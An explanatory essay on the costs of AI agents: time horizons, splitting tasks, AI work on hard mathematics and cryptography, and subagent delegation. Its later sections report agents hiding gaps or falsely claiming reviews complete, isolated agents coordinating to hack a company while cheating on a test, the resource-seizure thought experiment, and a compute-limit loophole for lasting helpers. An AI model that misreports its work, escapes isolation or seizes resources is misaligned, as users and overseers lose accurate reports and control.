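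OpenAI's figures for its own research work suggest that agents also do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If tasks of four to eight hours are twice as long on average, a constant failure rate predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, for them. The actual rate was 35%, according to EconoTimes. In March, agents finished 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 5% for the longer ones, but they finished 13%.

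METR's curve fits these numbers much better. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the curve predicts a success rate on the longer tasks of 32% in October and 14% in March. Its exact shape is disputable, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. But the choice of curve greatly affects costs. The table again assumes that an attempt costs 3% of the human price.

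| Task length, in horizons | Success if failure is constant | Cost per success, compared with a person | Success on METR's curve | Cost per success, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 25% | 12% | 36% | 8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% | 28% | 11% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96% | 20% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 31 times as much | 12% | 25% |

On METR's curve, the agent would remain cheaper than a person up to about 57 horizons. No one has measured success on tasks anywhere near that long, so the number mainly shows how sensitive the five-horizon limit is to the assumption behind it.

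The low costs on METR's curve are also averages over many tasks, so they are of little use to someone who needs one particular task done. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its success rate on the mixed third is 50%. Three attempts at each task would then complete 62.5% of the tasks, and further attempts could never raise the share above two-thirds. If the agent instead had a 50% chance on every task, three independent attempts at each would complete 87.5%.

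A sensible customer would therefore stop after a few failures and pay a person. If the agent gets up to three attempts, each costing 3% of what a person would charge, and a person takes over when all three fail, the average task in this example costs about 43% as much as giving all the work to people. If the attempts were independent, it would cost about 18%. The agent still saves money, but most of the remaining cost is human labor, which cheaper computing doesn't reduce.

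The right horizon also depends on the work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, while real work often has neither. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts OpenAI's horizon at about 16 minutes and Google's at about nine. Researchers choose which tasks they give to agents, so these figures don't measure ability alone. Still, the October success rates suggest a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours for such work. That would make the five-horizon limit less than 13 hours, even though METR's tests put the best models at about a work week.

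### Splitting the work into checked parts

Splitting a long task can avoid most of the cost of failure. Suppose a task is ten horizons long and the chance of failure is constant throughout. An agent that attempts it in one piece costs about 31 times as much as a person. If the agent instead does it in ten parts of one horizon each, and someone can tell whether each part is right before the next begins, each part takes two attempts on average and the whole task costs 6% as much as a person. If each check costs 5% of what a person would cost to do that part, the total rises to 16%.

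Splitting a long task into parts works only when an error shows up in the part where the agent made it. In a large program, each part may pass its own tests while the overall design is wrong. METR tries to exclude tasks that people can easily split. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Much of the work that fills a person's week is easier to divide, so agents may handle it more cheaply than their time horizons suggest.

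Agents can also check their own work along the way, as OpenHands did in the Rust experiments. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes doesn't have to start again, which may be one reason success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than they would if the failure rate were constant.

### When the long task is to write a program

Many of METR's tasks produce a direct solution, such as a program or a trained classifier. An agent that can do this work reduces D, the cost of making a direct solution in the break-even rule. The hypothetical $5,000 script would take an engineer about 42 hours at $120 an hour. If an agent has a horizon of that length and each attempt costs 3% of the human price, the script costs about $300, assuming two attempts on average. Using an existing agent at $2 per run is then cheaper only up to about 150 repetitions, down from about 2,525.

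As an agent's horizon gets longer, a company therefore has more reason to have the agent write the program instead of continuing to do the task directly. But a 42-hour program is about 17 times as long as a horizon of two and a half hours, so a person would probably have to divide the work and check each part.

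## One very hard problem: specialized systems and general models

A mathematical conjecture needs only one proof, so it counts as a single request in the break-even rule, like moving one alarm, and the expense of building a system to prove it can't be spread over repeat requests. But a proof of a famous conjecture may be worth millions of dollars to somebody, and there may be no known direct solution to compare the agent with.

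### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In a well-known thought experiment, people ask an AI to settle the hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone.

Writers usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reports that Minsky suggested such a program might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky in slightly different words, and refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The attribution to Minsky therefore seems to rest on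 later writers' reports. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the solar-system version famous in 2014.

The request in the story is a bounded task because it ends with a proof or a disproof. It is a better example of a task that could justify seizing resources than making ten paperclips is. More computing could greatly improve the chance of settling a hard conjecture, while a wire-bending machine already makes ten paperclips almost without fail.

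Anthropic made the same request in August 2026, with a much less dramatic result. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents vet its approaches, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it. Claude improved a related result, raising the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but didn't settle the hypothesis itself. Anthropic reports that Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. The run shows that an agent can work on an extremely hard problem, fail and stop, although one run with limited resources can't show what a system without limits would do.

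### AlphaFold 2

Some very hard problems have a direct solution. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, predicts the shape of a protein, which biologists had been trying to do for 50 years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The program takes the order of the amino acids and returns the positions of the atoms.

AlphaFold 2 first looks up related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues, calculates the shape, and repeats the calculation a few times using its previous output. The steps always run in the same order, so an agent would have nothing to plan. Predicting the shape of a protein of ordinary size takes minutes.

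The network learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured, and from its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 other proteins. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that training took about a week on 128 processor cores, followed by about four days of fine-tuning. Google's list price for eight such cores was $8 an hour, so the 11 days would have cost an outside customer about $34,000. DeepMind also paid a research team for years and ran many experiments before that final run.

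The largest expense was the data, which DeepMind didn't have to pay for. Staff of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, have estimated that an average structure would cost about $100,000 to measure again. At that price, replacing 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion. Without the archive, no company could have afforded a direct solution of this kind.

AlphaFold 2 also repays its cost only through repeated use. Someone who needed a single structure would have done better to pay a laboratory $100,000 than to fund the research team. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so the final training run cost less than 0.02 cents per protein.

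### From specialized provers to general models

Competition mathematics is harder to reduce to a fixed calculation because each problem needs its own argument. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialized systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines to draw and a program to work out what followed from them. AlphaProof handled the other subjects by searching for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

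Together, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on its three problems, far more time than the students had. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

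Thomas Hubert and colleagues later put AlphaProof's main training at about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI processors running for 20 days. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, that is about $3.8 million. AlphaProof had no archive of measured answers to learn from, so a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof practiced proving or disproving. The specialized system was therefore affordable partly because a general model already existed.

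A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Neither company published the cost. Researchers at ETH Zurich did publish costs for models that were publicly available at the time. The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 31% of the points, and its 24 answers cost about $400, or roughly $17 each. An occasional user could afford that, but the answers were usually incomplete or wrong.

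In 2026 the companies moved on to problems that no human had solved. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) dates the change to May, when an OpenAI language model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture about distances between points. General models also took over the work in Lean that AlphaProof had specialized in.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to verify that digital information is authentic, designed to stay secure against quantum computers. Researchers at Leiden and the Dutch research center CWI helped develop it, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

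Reviewers had studied HAWK for two years when Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. No deployed product relied on HAWK.

One Anthropic researcher worked with the model over the course of a week. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in the kind of cryptography HAWK uses, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. At $120 an hour, a 40-hour week adds $4,800, or about 5%, to the cost.

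The same $100,000 would pay a person at that rate for about 833 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. Nobody has published how many hours the human reviewers spent, so a direct comparison isn't possible. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) observes that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. A model trained on a wide range of text and able to test many combinations is well suited to such work.

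Checking the attack was easy because anyone can run it and see whether it succeeds. A second result, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 but was much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours preparing the paper and learning enough cryptography to validate the result. At $120 an hour, 300 to 500 hours would add $36,000 to $60,000. Specialists would probably have needed less time.

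### What a Millennium problem cost

The best public figures for a famous mathematical problem come from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each, was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can, finishing about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

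The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, and all the problems that OpenAI attempted used about 300 billion. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million. The true cost could be higher or lower, because OpenAI used an unreleased model and the calculation leaves out the text that the agents read. The calculation is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that executives quoted to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

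The prize would not cover $6.5 million, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it. The company launched the effort to evaluate its new model after hearing a rumor that others had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumor can change whether an attempt is worth its cost. Suppose a solution is worth $10 million to a company in publicity and knowledge. If the company estimates a 10% chance of success, it should spend no more than $1 million on the attempt. If a rumor raises that estimate to 80%, spending $6.5 million becomes reasonable.

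### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Williams recalls Bostrom's story of the solar system to explain why the announcement so excited people who work on AI.

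No one has published what the proof cost. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof, but notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much he used. The proof's length gives only a very rough minimum. At an assumed 15 tokens per line, writing its 17 million lines once takes 255 million tokens, which would cost about $12,750 at the GPT-6 Astra price. That excludes the search for the argument and the discarded drafts, which could have cost thousands of times as much.

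*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline from October 6 to November 16. That is 41 days, so Alpöge himself can't have spent more than 984 hours on the problem in that period. However, he had been preparing for it since he was a student, and several colleagues helped. The timeline also starts with a result that OpenAI had just published, which someone else had paid for.

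How much the human guidance saved is unclear. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Alpöge says he guided the work to a promising setting and Claude then far outpaced him. Claude had failed in August, with little guidance beyond encouragement. But by November the model and the available mathematics had changed, and probably the amount of computing too, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much an expert's guidance helped.

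People may also have been able to prove the result themselves. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though by his own account it was far from ready and had a number of problems. If mathematicians can complete it, they will be able to compare at least the time the AI took with the years of human work.

### The cost of the general model

All these sums are small compared with the cost of creating the models. The most expensive single training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the estimates Poleg charts, not counting other research computing and salaries. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models.

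The table compares the cost of each project with an illustrative training run of $300 million.

| Work | Computing cost | Projects that would cost as much as the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | $100,000 | 3,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | about $6.5 million | about 46 |
| All the problems OpenAI attempted | about $15 million | 20 |
| Riemann hypothesis | undisclosed | unknown |

The companies built these models to sell for many uses. Nobody would have paid $300 million just to find a flaw in HAWK, a scheme that no product used. OpenAI used the Navier–Stokes problem to test a model it was building anyway. The model was still in training when its agents began work on the problem, and the company switched them to a newer version partway through.

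Suppose a specialized system for one problem costs $1 million to build, while a general model costs $300 million to train and $100,000 to run on that problem. Building the specialized system would cost less than 1% as much as training the general model, but ten times as much as running a general model that already exists.

### When a specialized system is possible

The $1 million cost in this example rests on the assumption that somebody knows how to build the specialized system. That assumption was reasonable for protein structures because scientists had thousands of solved examples, every answer had the same form, and a program could measure each prediction's error. Training could therefore steadily improve the network without anyone having to explain how proteins fold.

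The Riemann hypothesis was a single unanswered question, so it offered no comparable examples. In August 2026, the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that none of Claude's approaches had a path to the hypothesis itself. A company ordering a specialized system that month wouldn't have known which branch of mathematics to train it on. The eventual proof drew on ideas from many parts of number theory, including an idea that became public only in October.

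Olympiad problems fall between these two. Nobody can list the steps of a solution in advance, but there are many past problems of similar difficulty, and Lean can check whether a proof is correct. That was enough to train AlphaProof, though training it cost far more than AlphaFold 2's final run. A reliable check alone doesn't make a specialized system possible, since the Riemann proof had one too. But it makes it practical to try many times, because both people and agents can tell which attempts succeeded.

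The general models' successes may therefore be weaker evidence about problems whose answers are hard to check. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In cryptography, people already took longer to validate the AES result than the model took to find it.

A general agent also doesn't need to replace a specialized system that works. An agent searching for a new drug would have to choose which proteins to study and what to do after a failed experiment, but it could get each protein's predicted shape from AlphaFold in minutes.

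## One request, many agents: what it costs an AI to start others

An agent can start another agent much as it calls a program like AlphaFold. Coding and research agents now do this routinely while working on a single request from a user. This is the closest real case to the plan Armstrong described, because the AI system itself decides that creating agents is a good way to do the job.

### How a subagent works

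A language model's context window is the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. Willison, in *Subagents*, puts the usual limit at about a million tokens and notes that results are often better below 200,000. An agent working on a large program can use up much of that space just by reading files. To avoid this, it can pass the reading to a subagent, a copy of itself that starts with a fresh context window and new instructions.

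In Willison's example, the coding agent Claude Code had to change how a website highlights the differences between two versions of a chapter. It first started a subagent called Explore, with instructions that listed the kinds of code to find, the folders to check and the keywords to look for. The lead agent waited a few seconds until Explore finished and returned a summary with the relevant files and line numbers. The lead agent could then start editing without having read everything Explore had searched. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent can go through dozens of files and return only a short summary.

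The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a "fork", a subagent that inherits the lead agent's whole conversation, not just a set of instructions, and that Claude can start on its own. By default, up to 20 subagents can run at once, and subagents can start others to a depth of three layers. An inherited conversation may contain conclusions that the lead agent has since abandoned. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, found that some smaller models act on an abandoned conclusion even when they have the evidence for the right one.

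### Why a second agent can save tokens

An agent rereads its earlier steps at every new step, so long runs become disproportionately expensive. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, express this as a sum. If each step adds one unit of text, an agent that takes 100 steps rereads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 units. Two agents that each take 50 steps reread 1,225 units apiece. If the first also sends the second a one-unit message, which the second rereads at each of its 50 steps, the total is 2,500 units, about half as much.

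Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting a run in two never increases this cost if only one step after the split depends directly on anything before it, and that step depends directly on only one earlier step. The proof assumes someone knows in advance where such a split is possible. A lead agent has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, the second agent must rediscover information the first already had.

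### Anthropic's research system

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher on an internal test than Opus 4 working alone.

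Multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and a single agent uses about four times as many, so the team uses roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent. If those averages also hold for the internal test, where the team scored 1.902 times as high as the single agent, the team used almost twice as many tokens per point (3.75 ÷ 1.902). The difference in cost would be smaller, since Sonnet's tokens cost less than Opus's.

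The 90.2% improvement doesn't show how much came from having several agents and how much from using more tokens. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they help "spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

One request in the internal test was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed. Anthropic recommends such teams for valuable tasks that have many parallel parts, involve more information than fits in one context window, or require many complicated tools. The teams work poorly on tasks with many dependencies, which Anthropic said include most coding tasks.

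Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so the engineers had to add rules to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and two to four subagents to make a direct comparison. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems* advises that most teams don't need several agents. *Building an internal agent* reports that subagents added to a company's system were not particularly important to its work, though they later proved useful for letting a model make single decisions within a fixed program.

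### Which tasks divide well

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations across nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave every system the same tools. In some teams the agents worked separately, while in others they reported to a lead agent, talked to one another, or did both. The table shows the relative change in success rate from the single agent to the best and worst kinds of team.

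| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news about a merger while another reads the official filings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was necessary.

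Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but there were exceptions on both sides of that threshold. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and the best team still did better. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time and one kind of team did much worse. Their full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to.

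The comparison also matched the amount of computing only roughly. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues describe no enforced token limit for each task, and that teams with a lead agent averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. That 285% increase is exactly the overhead that Kim and colleagues report for these teams. They describe the overhead as extra tokens, but it seems to be extra turns.

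Yuan and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. Three existing methods for organizing teams all did worse than a single agent on command-line work and on writing whole programs, but most did better on research and everyday assignments. Their own method starts a subagent only where it predicts that little information will have to pass between the agents. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, dividing the work this way raised the score on everyday assignments from 53.6 to 71.8 at almost no extra cost. The agents read 185 million tokens, down from 189 million, and wrote 3 million, up from 2 million.

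### One agent and several with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens to reason about questions that required linking several facts. With only 100 tokens, the best kind of team answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 29.0% for the single agent. With 500 tokens, the single agent led 39.0% to 38.0%, and at larger budgets it remained the best or statistically tied with the best.

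Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's members send. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

because the messages are derived from C, and a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes. But the inequality favors a single agent only if that agent makes full use of what it sees. Models often overlook relevant details in a very long context, in which case a team that filters the material may do better. Explore is useful in that situation, and the short questions in this experiment didn't create it.

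*PACE* (2026) lists several other comparisons with matched budgets. In one, Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate between agents often did no better than a simple majority vote. Such experiments are weaker evidence about subagents, since debating one question differs from dividing up a long job.

### Subagents in coding tools

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested subagents that people use by running Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, once with subagents available and once without. The runs cost $20,780 in total. The tasks included 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 28 very long jobs from LoopsBench. Tokens per solved task, in millions, are the average tokens per task divided by the success rate.

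| Agent | Bug fixes, alone | Bug fixes, with subagents | Long jobs, alone | Long jobs, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.2 | 3.6 | 217 | 101 |
| Codex | 1.9 | 4.7 | 53 | 207 |
| Kimi Code | 1.3 | 1.7 | 45 | 166 |

Subagents didn't help any of the three agents fix more bugs. Codex solved 71% of the bug fixes with or without them, while Claude Code fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code from 77% to 59%. On the long jobs, Claude Code solved six tasks with subagents and two without, so its cost per solved task halved despite the extra tokens, though that saving is uncertain with so few successes. The other two agents gained at most one task, and their cost per solved task nearly quadrupled.

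Li and colleagues found coordination problems in 650 of the 1,062 runs with subagents. More than a quarter of the problems arose when agents wrote to the same files or overwrote one another's work. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological data. It started 20 subagents after 17.5 minutes and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out, and Kimi Code never combined or tested the parts. The result passed 92 of 440 tests.

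Subagents didn't usually save time either. The average run took longer with them in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and task set. When an agent solved the same task both ways, it was faster with subagents in only 28% of cases.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which subagents did save time. Claude Code had started four of them to reorganize part of a program. Three had finished, after about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes. Because they ran at the same time, their work took about 12 minutes, while one agent would have needed about 25. If the time of the person waiting is worth $40 an hour, the difference is worth about $8.

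The session also involved work that a single agent would have avoided. Two subagents worked on the same area, so both had to learn how it was organized. Twice, when checking on their progress, the lead agent copied a subagent's full record, tens of thousands of tokens long, into its own context. Claude judged that these checks used more tokens than the duplicated work, but Garg had no token counts to confirm this. The copied text also stayed in the lead agent's context, so the agent processed it again on every later turn. A 30,000-token record would add 1.5 million tokens over 50 turns.

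### Starting an agent instead of building one

The fixed cost, G, makes building an agent so expensive for a single request. An AI that starts a copy of itself avoids this cost because its developer has already paid for the training. Starting the copy adds only the cost of running it and coordinating with it.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how letting a model start subagents changed cost and success on 166 office and research tasks. The average cost per task rose by between $0.10 and $4.20 for nearly every model. With Qwen-3.8-Max, it rose by $1.00 and the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, so the extra dollar is worth paying if success on the task is worth more than about $9.80. With Kimi K3, the success rate rose by the same amount and the average cost fell by $0.40.

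So the cost of building an agent no longer rules out the step Armstrong predicted. He argued that an AI is its controller's most powerful resource, and a second copy now costs a few dollars or less. The cost objection still applies to coordination, which is expensive enough to make subagents a poor choice for many bounded tasks. With subagents, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.20 more per task and succeeded less often, so they would not have been worth starting however valuable success was.

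### Do agents start others without being told to?

Some agents often start others without being told to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of roughly 100 to 500 files, with instructions that neither required nor prohibited subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 started subagents in 61 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5 in 44, and the open model GLM-5.3 in 74. Claude Opus 5 appears to start them only when a user asks.

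Delegation was useful for these reviews, even though all the files fit into one context window. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. Agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects with subagents and 49.9% without. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these in which the agent hid the gap or falsely claimed the review was complete rose from 81% to 94%. A user who relies on the final report may therefore not notice that part of the delegated work is missing.

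Ding and colleagues measured how often models started subagents on 77 tasks that the researchers judged didn't need them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 72 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 on 23 and Kimi K3 on 13. The models would probably delegate less often without prompting, because the lead agent's instructions explained delegation and gave examples of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated on 7 of the 77 tasks when it had general-purpose subagents and on 44 when it had specialists.

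Even good delegation can be expensive. In one version of the test, the researchers gave DeepSeek an ideal plan for when to delegate and what to delegate. On the tasks it completed, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps than a single agent but cost about 3.2 times as much. Its success rate hardly changed, so the extra cost is worth paying only when the user needs the result sooner.

### Temporary helpers and lasting agents

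The low cost of subagents is weak evidence about the agents that worry AI safety researchers. Explore only had to find some code. It had no money or lasting goal of its own, and it stopped when it returned its summary. Tyler imagined helpers that gather resources and keep running after their maker has finished. Those are a different kind of agent, even if the same model could run both.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the last subagent typically finished 83% of the way through a run with Codex, 94% with Kimi Code and at the very end with Claude Code. When Kimi Code ran out of time on the biological program, the 18 unfinished subagents were cut off too. But the records stop at the end of each run, so it's unclear whether a subagent would have continued if the software had allowed it. Agents given a limited task can still act beyond it. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's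 agents, which were supposed to run in isolation, coordinated to hack the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

Cost gives a planner a reason to keep subagents temporary. Suppose a subagent costs $1 an hour to run and finishes its part of a job in six minutes. It costs ten cents if it then stops, but $8,760 if it runs for a year. The extra spending adds nothing once the request is complete, so a planner that accounts for cost will end the subagent as soon as the result arrives.

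That reason disappears if the planner doesn't count the computing its helpers use. Armstrong found this loophole in limits on an AI's own computing. Telling a helper to stop would then use a few of the planner's tokens and save it none.
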